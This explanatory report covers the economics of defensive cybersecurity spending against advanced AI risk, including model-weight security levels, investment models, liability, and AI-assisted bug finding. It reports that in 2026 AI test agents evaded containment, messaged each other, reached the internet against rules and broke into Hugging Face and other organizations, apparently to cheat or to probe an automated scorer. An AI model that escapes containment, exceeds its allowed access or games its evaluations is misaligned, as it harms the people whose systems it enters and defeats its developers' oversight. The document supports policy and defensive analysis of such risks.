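# Trade-offs of defensive cybersecurity investment as a response to advanced AI risk

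## What is defensive security spending against AI risk meant to do?

Defensive cybersecurity means keeping intruders out of computer systems, detecting those who get in, and repairing the damage. Companies and governments were paying for it long before anyone worried about AI, but advanced AI adds reasons to spend more. Trained AI models are worth stealing, and people can use them to attack others. In 2026, several models also broke into other organizations' computers during testing at the companies that built them, although nobody had told them to.

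Defensive spending can take three forms. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, can protect its own systems and secrets. Everybody else can harden their software and infrastructure, which means making them more difficult to attack before an attack comes. And a developer whose new model is very good at hacking can limit access to vetted users so that defenders can work with it first. Much of the cost of restricting access is the sales that the developer gives up.

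Some of these dangers justify more than one kind of spending. Theft of AI systems by states or criminals is the main reason to protect the developer. Misuse of AI by attackers is the reason for both hardening and restricted access. The unauthorized break-ins come from AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little human direction. These break-ins are a problem for the developer, who has to contain the agents, and for the owners of the systems the agents reach.

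### Protecting the developer

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are the most valuable thing to steal. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, explained in a report on preventing such theft that producing weights takes data, research and enormous amounts of computing, all of which are expensive. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and needs only the model's basic structure, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and computers to run it on. RAND put the cost of running a model in 2024 at under half a cent for roughly 750 words. The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions and without being monitored. By RAND's count, at least one and arguably two models that were among the most capable of their time had already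 leaked and could not be recovered.

Developers also have algorithmic insights to protect, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. These are harder to secure. RAND left model architecture out of its study partly because the information is small enough for an engineer to memorize and many more people need to know it to do their jobs.

Defensive spending is also meant to protect the developer's ordinary office and engineering systems. In September 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's model Claude to reach OpenAI's private code during a security test, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). A month later, Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, relayed a report that AI agents had got into Anthropic's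 business systems through third-party software. Private code and business software are separate from model weights, which a developer may guard far better than its office tools, but source code also contains some of the developer's algorithmic insights.

How much protection a system needs depends on who might attack it. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels by the kind of attacker a system at each level could hold off.

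| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; more experienced ones who attack everyone at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups for whom the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
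| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, in the sort of operation they can run more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of targets that such a state wants most |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has also taken every measure listed for SL1 and SL2. RAND put disgruntled employees and crime syndicates in the same row because robust defense against either takes a comparable investment, though not quite the same measures.

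RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that made stealing the weights a priority. RAND also words its claims more cautiously at higher levels: an SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to". In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, since it would require, among many other things, keeping weights on a completely isolated network except in production use. RAND did not prescribe a level; its report links measures to likely results and leaves others to decide which results are worth the investment. Developers don't need to choose a level for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and run, because guarding a copy of public weights would serve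 no purpose.

### Hardening everyone else

An invented example is the quickest way to explain a few security terms that the rest of this report uses often.

Suppose a small firm sells appointment software to three thousand clinics, and one of its programmers forgot to make the program check who is asking for a patient's file. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. It may harm nobody for a decade, until somebody works out a series of requests that reliably pulls every file out of a clinic's computer. That method is an exploit. As long as the firm doesn't know about the flaw, there is no fix for it, and the flaw is called a zero-day because the firm has had zero days to deal with it.

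Remediation begins when a researcher phones the firm to report a bug and ends when the last clinic installs the patch. The firm has to confirm the bug, decide whether to fix it before the forty others in the queue, write a patch, make sure the patch doesn't break the billing, and release it. Three thousand clinics then have to install it, and some of them have no technical staff and haven't updated anything since the spring. Each clinic stays exposed until it installs the patch, however quickly the firm released it.

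Attackers exploit the delay between a patch's release and its installation. Between 2015 and 2018, the criminals behind SamSam, a program that locked victims' files and demanded a ransom, broke in through flaws that had been made public between 2010 and 2012, according to RAND. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw for which a patch had been available for more than two years. Releasing a patch can also help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw it fixes. In November 2026, Google's threat researchers warned that attackers were automating this study with AI and then targeting servers whose owners had not yet updated, according to The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026). Small hospitals, town governments and other trailing-edge organizations are vulnerable to this because they have little security staff or money and update slowly.

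*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public register of reported AI-assisted attacks, lists 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. The AI reportedly did attack work itself in 79 of the 2026 cases, up from 13 in 2025. The register counts only published reports, so some of the increase may reflect greater attention, and its compilers grade only about half of their 289 entries since 2023 as confirmed. In most entries, the AI assisted a human attacker rather than running the operation.

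Still, officials reported specific cases in the autumn of 2026. Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents, of which four succeeded and two targeted critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source program that connects existing AI models to hacking tools. According to the FBI, hackers used ARTEX to steal the personal details of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions (enikos.gr, *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing the Washington Post). An intruder using the tool can go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to the same warning as quoted by The Blaze. When one American company wanted to pay its attackers, they replied that they were too busy and would be back when they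 had capacity (TechRadar, *'We are too busy currently'*, citing Reuters).

### Reserving the strongest models for defenders

ARTEX's developer built it to test security, but removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub in October after reports of criminal use. A model that can find the missing check in the clinic software will find it for a thief as well as for the firm. Restricting access is one response to this problem.

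AI developers have started to choose who gets access to models that can find security flaws. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing around its model Claude Mythos and named JPMorgan Chase among the early partners. The Blaze reports that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in its preview stage. OpenAI has a program called Daybreak for vulnerability testing and research. The aim is for defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers have tools as good.

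The head start is temporary, however. In August 2026, OpenAI expected that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon have abilities comparable to its own models. What the vetted users find will help the clinics only if the clinics get the fixes before those models catch up.

### When the intruder is the developer's own model

RAND designed its 2024 scale around the threat of theft. The scale has no level for a break-in by a developer's own model, such as the one in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

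OpenAI was testing how well its models, including an internal research model it never meant to release, could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and it ran them as agents in closed test environments. Controls were meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in this test, apart from one another, but the controls failed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated anyway, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face.

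Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 production machines, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July, and by then agents had also gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. It connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

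Many of the test tasks were impossible, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack on Hugging Face mainly to agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions. According to METR, however, the agents could already produce the answers and seem to have attacked mostly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They were trying to guard against a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not contain, so the attack gained them nothing. METR's investigators stand by their conclusions, but they spent six days on OpenAI's premises, had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they call often unreliable, and gave OpenAI the right to redact non-public information.

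In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. In late June, a security alert led staff to similar activity, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several signs. Afterwards, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights, delayed its largest training runs, and spent money on better-isolated test environments and much more monitoring of its models' reasoning. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company also concluded that alignment, meaning whether a model pursues what its developers intend, had failed as much as security had. If that is right, better security addresses only part of the problem.

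The Hugging Face incident was one of several. OpenAI apologized to Australia and named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations its models may have affected, and also lists incidents at Google, Meta and Anthropic. Those three companies blamed test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet. California has since sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleges 80 incidents of lost control, including the one at Hugging Face (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

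India's case is the most useful for thinking about spending. On 15 October, its national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that AI models under test had entered Indian organizations' live systems and read confidential records. None of the victims had noticed, according to Khaleej Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026); they found out because the AI companies came forward. An official told The Indian Express (*IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*) that the damage was limited, and that in one case the agents had simply found passwords stored in plain text. CERT-In also described criminals using AI tools on Indian targets for profit.

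The Washington Post analysis relayed by enikos.gr distinguishes the risk from machines with goals of their own from the risk of people using capable software against each other, and argues that fear of the first distracts from the second. The distinction matters a great deal to a developer deciding how to contain its models, but hardly at all to the firm with the plain-text passwords, since either kind of intruder could have used them. Better protection of credentials would not have been enough at Hugging Face, where the agents used zero-days as well as carelessly exposed credentials.

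Critics of spending much more on defensive security raise three objections. Strong security slows AI research and keeps products from people who would benefit from them. It concentrates power in the few companies and states that can afford it, or that decide who may use the most capable models. It also diverts money and skilled people from other work, including other work on AI risk, where they might do more good.

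## How much security is worth paying for, and why do firms buy too little?

A sensible firm stops spending on security when the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of loss, which usually leaves some risk of a break-in. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) turned this idea into a short model that economists still build on. With one addition, the model also explains how society can end up with too little security even when every firm chooses well for itself.

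### What one firm should spend

Gordon and Loeb consider a firm with one set of information to protect, such as a customer list. If the firm spends nothing more on security, an attack has a probability v of succeeding. They call this probability the vulnerability. L is the money the firm would lose in a breach, multiplied by the probability of an attack. The firm's expected loss is therefore vL.

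Spending z lowers the probability of a successful attack from v to S(z,v). Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar helps, that it helps less than the dollar before it, and that no sum of money brings the probability all the way to zero. The firm should choose the z that makes the following as large as possible:

[v − S(z,v)]L − z

The first term is the expected loss that the spending prevents. The second is what the firm pays.

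Suppose the firm that sells appointment software to three thousand clinics is certain to be attacked, the attack has an even chance of succeeding (v = 0.5), and a breach would cost the firm $10 million. Without any spending, the expected loss is $5 million. Suppose also that S = v/(az + 1), one of the forms Gordon and Loeb studied, with a = 1 per million dollars, so that the first million halves the risk. The best z, in millions, is then √5 − 1, or about $1.24 million, which reduces the breach risk to 22%.

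That is still more than a one-in-five chance of losing $10 million, so a nervous director might want to spend $2 million instead. Doing so would cut the risk to 17%, but the extra $760,000 would prevent only about $570,000 of expected loss.

### The 37% cap

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that optimal security spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss for two families of breach functions, v/(az + 1)^β with β of at least 1, and v^(az+1). Optimal spending is often much lower. When β = 1, as in the clinic example, the limit is 25%, and the firm's $1.24 million is just under that.

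They left open whether the cap holds for other functions. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) proved that it holds for every log-convex function, meaning that each additional dollar removes the same share of the remaining risk as the previous dollar, or a smaller one. Baryshnikov independently proved the same result, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022).

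The proof starts from R, the expected loss that remains at the best level of spending, z. At that level, one more dollar prevents one dollar of loss, which is a fraction 1/R of what remains. Every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction of the loss remaining at the time, so the spending shrank the loss by a factor of at least e^(z/R). The original expected loss, vL, is therefore at least R·e^(z/R), and z/vL is at most (z/R)·e^(−z/R). This bound is never larger than 1/e, and it equals 1/e only when the firm spends exactly as much as the expected loss that remains.

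Lelarge also gives a reason to expect log-convexity. If protections work independently, each one multiplies the risk by some factor, and a sensible buyer starts with those that cut the most risk per dollar.

But real defenses may not behave like this. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a function that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and makes it worth spending close to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one smoothness condition, the share came close to 100%. His functions describe threats that a firm can nearly eliminate for a fixed price, with each dollar buying almost as much protection as the last, so it makes little sense to stop halfway. He adds that there is no reason to assume that either of Gordon and Loeb's original families of functions describes any real defense.

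Fixed costs are another problem, as Gordon and Loeb acknowledge. Their 37% cap assumes the firm already has some security, so new spending brings no fixed cost. The isolated network that RAND listed among its SL5 requirements is a very large fixed cost, and a developer gets little from building half of one. The 37% figure is therefore unsuitable as a ceiling on a frontier developer's security spending.

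With the second family of functions, it can be right to spend nothing on information that is very easy to steal. This result is less famous but may matter more here. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, where L is $400,000, the firm should spend nothing if v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. They have in mind secrets that can leak in many ways, such as a company's plan to sell one of its divisions. Algorithmic insights, which engineers can memorize, seem similar. If they are, a developer might reasonably guard its weights closely and accept that many of its ideas will get out.

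### Losses that fall on other people

In the clinic example, the firm counted only its own $10 million loss. Suppose a breach would also cost the clinics and their patients $90 million. The total loss, L, is then $100 million, and the right amount to spend is about $6.1 million, which lowers the breach risk to 7%.

| | Firm counts its own loss | Everyone's loss counts |
|---|---|---|
| L | $10 million | $100 million |
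| Best spending | $1.24 million | $6.1 million |
| Breach risk | 22% | 7% |

The extra $4.8 million would prevent about $15 million of expected loss, but only $1.5 million of that would be the firm's, so a well-run firm won't spend it. Economists call a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality, and here that externality accounts for the whole gap between the columns.

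For a frontier developer, the gap could be much wider. A developer whose weights are stolen loses some of its lead, customers and reputation, but it still has its own copy and can keep selling access to it. The people whom the thief then attacks with an unrestricted model may lose far more, and they have no say in the developer's security budget. Containment failures can also harm outsiders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, that company had to deal with an intrusion that OpenAI could have prevented.

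Two factors limit this underinvestment. Developers already pay for some of the protection that everyone else wants, because they have strong commercial reasons to keep their weights from competitors. And if an equally capable open-weight model will be released in six months, a theft adds to the harm to third parties only during those six months.

Customers could make up part of the difference by refusing to buy insecure products, but they usually can't tell which products are insecure. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes this problem in the early years of the internet, when companies could easily demonstrate what a new system could do but its security was hard to measure, so they often put off security work.

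But low spending is sometimes reasonable. A firm that doesn't know which of its systems is weakest may do better to wait, see where intruders get in, and fix those weaknesses. This works when the firm can recover from the breach, but it is a bad policy for model weights, because nobody can recall a leaked copy.

### When nobody knows how large the loss is

Gordon and Loeb warn that they did not intend the model for national assets or catastrophic losses. They assume the firm is risk-neutral, so a 1% chance of losing $100 million counts the same as a certain loss of $1 million. Most people would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe, and the more risk-averse they are, the more they should spend.

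Even for someone who is risk-neutral, a small chance of an enormous loss can largely determine the best level of spending. In the clinic example, adding a 1% chance that the loss is $100 billion instead of $100 million raises the best spending from $6.1 million to about $22 million. Some 90% of the expected loss then comes from the unlikely case, about which people know least. The best spending is $9 million if the chance is 0.1% and $49 million if it is 5%. People who disagree widely about the probability would therefore disagree much less about the budget, because with this breach function spending grows roughly with the square root of the loss.

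Not knowing how well the security works is a bigger problem. For the same $100 million loss, if each dollar buys a tenth as much protection as before (a = 0.1), the best spending doubles to about $12.4 million, and the remaining risk is 22% instead of 7%. If each dollar buys a hundredth as much, the best spending is zero, because even the first dollar would prevent less than a dollar of loss. RAND's experts had this sort of disagreement about security against the most capable states. A case for spending more therefore needs evidence that the spending would stop the thief, as well as an argument that a stolen model would be terrible.

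The model also assumes a fixed number of attacks, but attackers respond to defenses, as they do in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026). The fixed-attack model also leaves out firms that avoid the risk by using less AI, which has its own drawbacks.

### When one organization's safety depends on another's

"Security failure is caused at least as often" by bad incentives as by bad design, Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, argue, because modern systems join machines whose owners want different things. How much damage this does depends on how the owners' efforts combine. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, compares them to people building a city wall. If the wall's strength depends on all their work added together, he calls it total effort. If the enemy will come over the lowest stretch, he calls it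 weakest link. (He also has a "best shot" case, in which only the highest of several walls matters, much as one good patch can serve everybody.)

Searching shared software for flaws is close to total effort. Suppose ten firms rely on the same free program, and each faces the risk in the clinic example and stands to lose $10 million. Each firm wants the group to spend $1.24 million in total and is happy for the other nine to pay. The right total is $6.1 million, because finding a flaw protects all ten firms. Adding firms raises the right total but doesn't change the total they actually spend.

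Now suppose the ten share a network, and an intruder who gets into one gets into all. If they are identical, each should spend $1.24 million, and each is willing to if it trusts the others to do the same. Without that trust, a member has no reason to spend more than the least careful of the others, and all ten can end up spending little or nothing. But real networks include small hospitals and town governments. A member that would lose only $2 million in a breach has no reason to spend anything, and then the other nine gain nothing from their own spending. They would do better to pay for the tenth member's security.

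Lelarge found a similar problem in larger networks where infections spread from one computer to another. Firms always invest too little for the network as a whole. In some cases, a firm has less incentive to invest as more of its neighbors do, because their security already protects it. In other cases, its incentive grows as more neighbors invest, but then firms may all wait for others to start.

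Security within one company can depend on both its weakest contributor and everyone's combined effort. One careless programmer can introduce a flaw, while testing benefits from everyone's work. A Harvard summary of *The Economics of Information Security* therefore concludes that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but better programmers. A company can also avoid the weakest-link problem by designing systems that keep working when one part fails. *The Weakest Link Fallacy* compares well-engineered systems to planes, which keep flying when one engine fails.

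No one plans security for the AI industry as a whole. If four developers have models of about the same ability, a thief who wants such a model needs to steal from only one of them. If three are careful and the fourth is not, the three protect their own lead over competitors, but they do much less for the public than their security budgets suggest.

### Liability, subsidies and rules

One remedy is to make firms pay for the harm they cause. If a court will make the software firm compensate clinics and patients in full, its loss L becomes $100 million and it will choose to spend $6.1 million without an official telling it what to buy. This fails if the firm can't pay. A firm worth $30 million can lose no more than that, so it will spend about $2.9 million and leave a 13% risk. Even a very rich developer might be unable to pay for the largest harms that people fear from a stolen model.

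Victims also have to know that they were harmed and who harmed them. The Indian organizations didn't know they had been harmed, and Hugging Face didn't know at first who was responsible. If a thief used a stolen model in later attacks, it would be even harder to trace those attacks to the company that lost the model.

Varian shows that the right liability rule depends on how the parties' efforts combine. In the total-effort case, the party that can prevent the failure most cheaply should bear the whole cost. For stolen weights that is surely the developer, since a clinic can do nothing to guard them. In the weakest-link case, this rule backfires because a party that expects full compensation has no reason to be careful, and its carelessness is enough to make the system fail. A court should instead set a standard of care and hold liable only those who fall below it. Someone then has to define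 that standard and keep it current as attackers' tools change every few months.

Insurance might encourage firms to buy more security. In 2017 the U.S. Department of Homeland Security hoped that insurers would base premiums on how well customers protected themselves, according to *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017). Insurers can do this for ordinary breaches because they see many of them, but they have no comparable record of frontier model thefts.

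A subsidy lowers the price of security without changing who bears the loss from a breach. If the government paid 90% of the software firm's security bill, the firm would choose to spend a total of $6.1 million, which is the right amount. Taxpayers would contribute about $5.5 million of that, including about $600,000 that the firm would have spent anyway. Firms would also start to describe ordinary computer spending as security. Subsidies make the most sense for trailing-edge organizations on shared networks, because they can't afford the work and their neighbors benefit from it. The case for subsidizing frontier developers is weaker because they can usually pay for security themselves.

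Governments can also require security directly. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) examines seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set up these systems believed the market alone would not produce adequate protection. The report concludes that such a system needs competent leadership with enough resources, clear requirements, compliance checks, and penalties or withdrawn benefits for firms that don't comply. Where one of these was weak, more firms failed to adopt the security measures. The report then compares four approaches for AI developers.

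| Approach | Who has to comply | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | All developers of high-risk models | High | Heavy |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government | Medium | Varies with the use |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that volunteer | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | None imposed |

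These ratings are the researchers' judgments, based on case studies, interviews and earlier literature, and the researchers didn't estimate any of the burdens in dollars. Philanthropic gifts to RAND paid for the work, including one from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. Mitch and colleagues don't say which option is best. They think strict rules may be warranted if frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but warn that overly strict ones could limit innovation, keep small firms out and hurt American competitiveness. The weakest-link problem is another reason to prefer wide coverage, since thieves will look for developers that haven't adopted voluntary protections.

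A rule can also make firms spend money on paperwork that doesn't improve security. Suppose the government makes the software firm spend the right amount, $6.1 million, but half of it goes on such paperwork. The breach risk is then 12% instead of 7%, which is still lower than the 22% the firm would have chosen for itself. On these numbers, society is better off with the rule than without it unless more than about 70% of the money goes on paperwork.

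Much depends on how inspectors check security. In the government-enforced approach that Mitch and colleagues outline, government testers would try to break into developers' systems. The federal-use and industry approaches would rely on regular scans for known flaws and periodic outside audits. A tester who gets in through an out-of-date server shows that the company isn't fully following its policy on installing updates, which an auditor could miss by confirming only that the policy exists.

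## Has AI made attacking or defending cheaper?

The clinic calculations used a fixed price for protection. If better tools made each dollar buy twice as much protection, the right amount to spend, counting everyone's losses, would fall from $6.1 million to $4.5 million, and the breach risk would still drop from 7% to 5%. AI may be such a tool, because it can search code for flaws much faster than people can. But attackers can use it too, and finding a flaw is only one step in attacking or defending.

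### From a suspicion to a fix

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) divides a defender's work on a vulnerability into five steps. First, a model generates candidates, or suspected flaws in the code. Somebody then validates them by reproducing the problem and discarding mistakes and duplicates. The third step is to prove impact by showing what an attacker could do with the flaw, which helps to decide how urgent it is. Somebody then prepares a fix, with tests to show that it works. Finally, the maintainers, the programmers responsible for the software, review the fix and release it.

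Each step has a total cost for the whole campaign: G for generating, V for validating, R for preparing fixes and T for the maintainers' review. If a campaign produces N candidates and a share p of them are genuine, then

cost per accepted fix = (G + V + R + T) / (N × p)

The cost of proving impact is missing because maintainers can accept a fix without that proof.

Suppose the appointment-software firm has a model scan its code and gets 1,000 candidate flaws at $20 each, and 10% of them are real. Labor costs $100 an hour. Each candidate takes 2 hours to validate, and each real flaw takes 8 hours to fix and 6 to review.

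| Step | Calculation | Total | Per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating candidates | 1,000 × $20 | $20,000 | $200 |
| Validating them | 1,000 × 2 hours × $100 | $200,000 | $2,000 |
| Preparing fixes | 100 × 8 hours × $100 | $80,000 | $800 |
| Maintainer review | 100 × 6 hours × $100 | $60,000 | $600 |
| Whole campaign | | $360,000 | $3,600 |

Halving the validation time saves $1,000 per fix, compared with $100 from halving the model's price. Accuracy matters even more. If 20% of the candidates were genuine, a fix would cost $2,500. If a model cost half as much but only 5% of its candidates were genuine, the cost would rise to $5,600 because staff would spend more time checking false alarms.

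Public discussion has still focused on the cost of running the model. Anthropic reported that a thousand runs of Claude Mythos Preview on one project cost under $20,000, which people shortened to "a $20,000 bug". The runs produced several dozen findings, so Pesoli and colleagues put the model cost at roughly $400 to $800 per finding, assuming "several dozen" means 24 to 48. The run that found the best-known flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. None of these figures includes the time people spent checking the results.

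### What happened at Firefox

The best evidence on the later steps comes from Mozilla's Firefox browser. In early 2026, Anthropic spent two weeks using Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model it then sold, to look for new flaws in Firefox. The model scanned nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those as high severity.

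That is about one vulnerability for every five reports. At that rate, the fix in the invented example would cost about $2,500. But the other 90 reports were not all mistakes. Mozilla had encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each item, and some of the reported crashes had no bearing on security.

Neither company published what the work cost. Pesoli and colleagues make a rough estimate by assuming that validation took between half an hour and two hours per report, at $100 to $250 an hour. Validating all the reports would then have cost between $5,600 and $56,000, compared with a guessed $5,000 to $20,000 for running the model.

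Mozilla then built its own system. Mozilla's engineers point a model at one file, tell it that the file contains a bug, and ask it to find the bug and write a test case that triggers it. The model runs the test and keeps trying. Many of these jobs run in parallel on disposable virtual machines, and the rest of the system removes duplicates and passes the findings to the engineers who handle security bugs.

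Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the April release of Firefox fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Across all its releases that month, it fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Of the other 152, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found 111 itself, about a third of them with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older methods. AI therefore accounts for roughly four in five of April's fixes.

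Mozilla had tried earlier models, such as GPT-4, but they only read the code and raised too many false alarms to be useful. A model that has to produce a working test discards most of its false alarms before a person sees them. In the invented example, this would reduce the cost of validation, the most expensive step.

People still had to fix the bugs. More than 100 contributed code, and Mozilla describes long days over several months. At 14 hours per fix, the figure from the invented example, 423 fixes would take about 5,900 hours, or a week and a half of work for each of 100 people. Two volunteers each working ten hours a week would need more than five years.

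Some older defensive work has proved good value for money. Firefox runs each website's code in a sandbox, an isolated process that limits the damage when something goes wrong. Researchers had found several ways out by tampering with objects that the browser's more privileged code relied on. Mozilla changed the design so that nobody could alter those objects, rather than fixing each escape separately. Its logs now record many failed attempts by models to use this route. If a change like that took 400 hours, it would cost $40,000, about the same as 11 fixes in the example, and it would also block escapes that nobody had thought of yet.

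Firefox is a favorable case because Mozilla already had testing systems, a security team and a routine for releasing fixes. Pesoli and colleagues also warn that published campaigns come mostly from well-resourced organizations with good reasons to report success, and that failed campaigns rarely become public.

### Who pays to check the reports

According to Mozilla, AI-written bug reports to open-source projects were known mostly as "unwanted slop" until early 2026. They looked plausible but were often wrong, and an expert could spend an afternoon disproving a report that took a moment to write.

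Open-source software is free for anyone to use and change, and volunteers maintain much of it. Suppose the thousand candidates in the example concern an open-source program, and whoever ran the model sends them to the maintainers unchecked. The sender has spent $20,000, while the maintainers face 3,400 hours of work worth $340,000, much of it unpaid. If the sender validates the candidates and prepares the fixes first, the maintainers' share drops to $60,000.

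This is the same kind of externality as the harm to patients from the clinic firm's breach. Pesoli and colleagues want the companies that depend on open-source software to run the searches, check the results and deliver finished fixes. They would judge such projects by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. That is a better measure than the number of bugs found, which a sender can raise by giving the maintainers more work.

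Cheap candidates also disrupt reward programs, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Suppose a project pays $500 for each genuine flaw and spends $200 checking each report. A sender who spends $20 per candidate and is right one time in ten receives $50 per report on average, so he sends as many as he can. Sending reports stays profitable until his accuracy falls to 4%, when the project spends $5,000 on checking for each genuine flaw, plus the reward.

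Requiring a working test case would move that cost to the sender, who would then need more than $2,200 per genuine flaw to break even at the example's prices. The project would have to raise its reward, but it would save $2,000 of its own labor each time, and AI could make the tests cheaper to write. Firefox's engineers told Anthropic that they trusted its reports because they came with minimal test cases, detailed demonstrations and proposed fixes.

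Google's vulnerability reward programs paid out a record of more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024. In April 2026, Google revised its Android and Chrome rewards to favor the kinds of reports it considers most useful for security. Pesoli and colleagues expect other large programs to make similar changes, paying less for unconfirmed suspicions and more for reports that save the recipient work.

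### Why a cheap bug is not a cheap attack

An attacker usually can't take over Firefox with a single serious bug. Attackers generally need to use several exploits together to break into the sandboxed process, escape from it, and get past the operating system's protections.

Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the flaws the company had reported to Mozilla and asked for exploits that could read and write a file on the target computer. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two successful exploits, or about $2,000 each. Both worked only in a test environment without the sandbox and some other defenses, so they would have failed against the real browser.

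Working exploits sell for far more. In 2024, the exploit buyer Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit, up to $5 million for Android, and $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone. Google's entire reward budget for 2025 would have bought about three of the iPhone exploits. Buyers pay for an exploit that works reliably, that the target won't notice and that nobody else has. Prices had been rising because products were getting harder to break into. If AI made such exploits easy to produce, prices should fall, but offers from 2024 are too old to show whether they have.

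Pesoli and colleagues also give a formula for the cost of a flaw with proven impact, which can apply to an attacker. Like the defender, the attacker pays to generate and validate candidates. He doesn't pay to fix flaws, but he has to work out how to use them, and only some will be usable. If he spends 40 hours on each genuine flaw in the example and can use one in ten, each usable flaw costs him $62,000.

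| What changes | Defender's cost per fix | Attacker's cost per usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3,600 | $62,000 |
| The model's price halves | $3,500 | $61,000 |
| Validation takes half as long | $2,600 | $52,000 |
| Preparing and reviewing a fix takes half as long | $2,900 | $62,000 |
| Working out how to use a flaw takes 4 hours, not 40 | $3,600 | $26,000 |

Comparing the two columns directly makes no sense, since a defender needs many fixes and an attacker may need only one way in. But the rows show why the answer depends on which skill improves. Better validation helps both sides, while progress in writing exploits helps attackers much more, partly because many defenders don't need exploits. Mozilla, for example, generally doesn't build them. It assumes that certain memory errors are dangerous and fixes them.

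In March 2026, Anthropic argued that defenders had the advantage because its model was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. It warned that this gap was unlikely to last very long. Four months later, OpenAI's agents used zero-days in the attack on Hugging Face, so the gap had at least narrowed.

Attackers also have alternatives to exploits. Suppose a criminal can get into a clinic for $5,000 by phoning its staff and pretending to be from the software company. If the cost of a usable flaw falls from $62,000 to $26,000, he will still use the phone, because an exploit would have to cost less than $5,000 before he switched. AI may also make the phone calls cheaper. But if a target's staff aren't fooled by such calls, as one would hope of a frontier developer, an exploit may be the cheapest way in, and then the lower price matters a great deal.

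### How breaches begin

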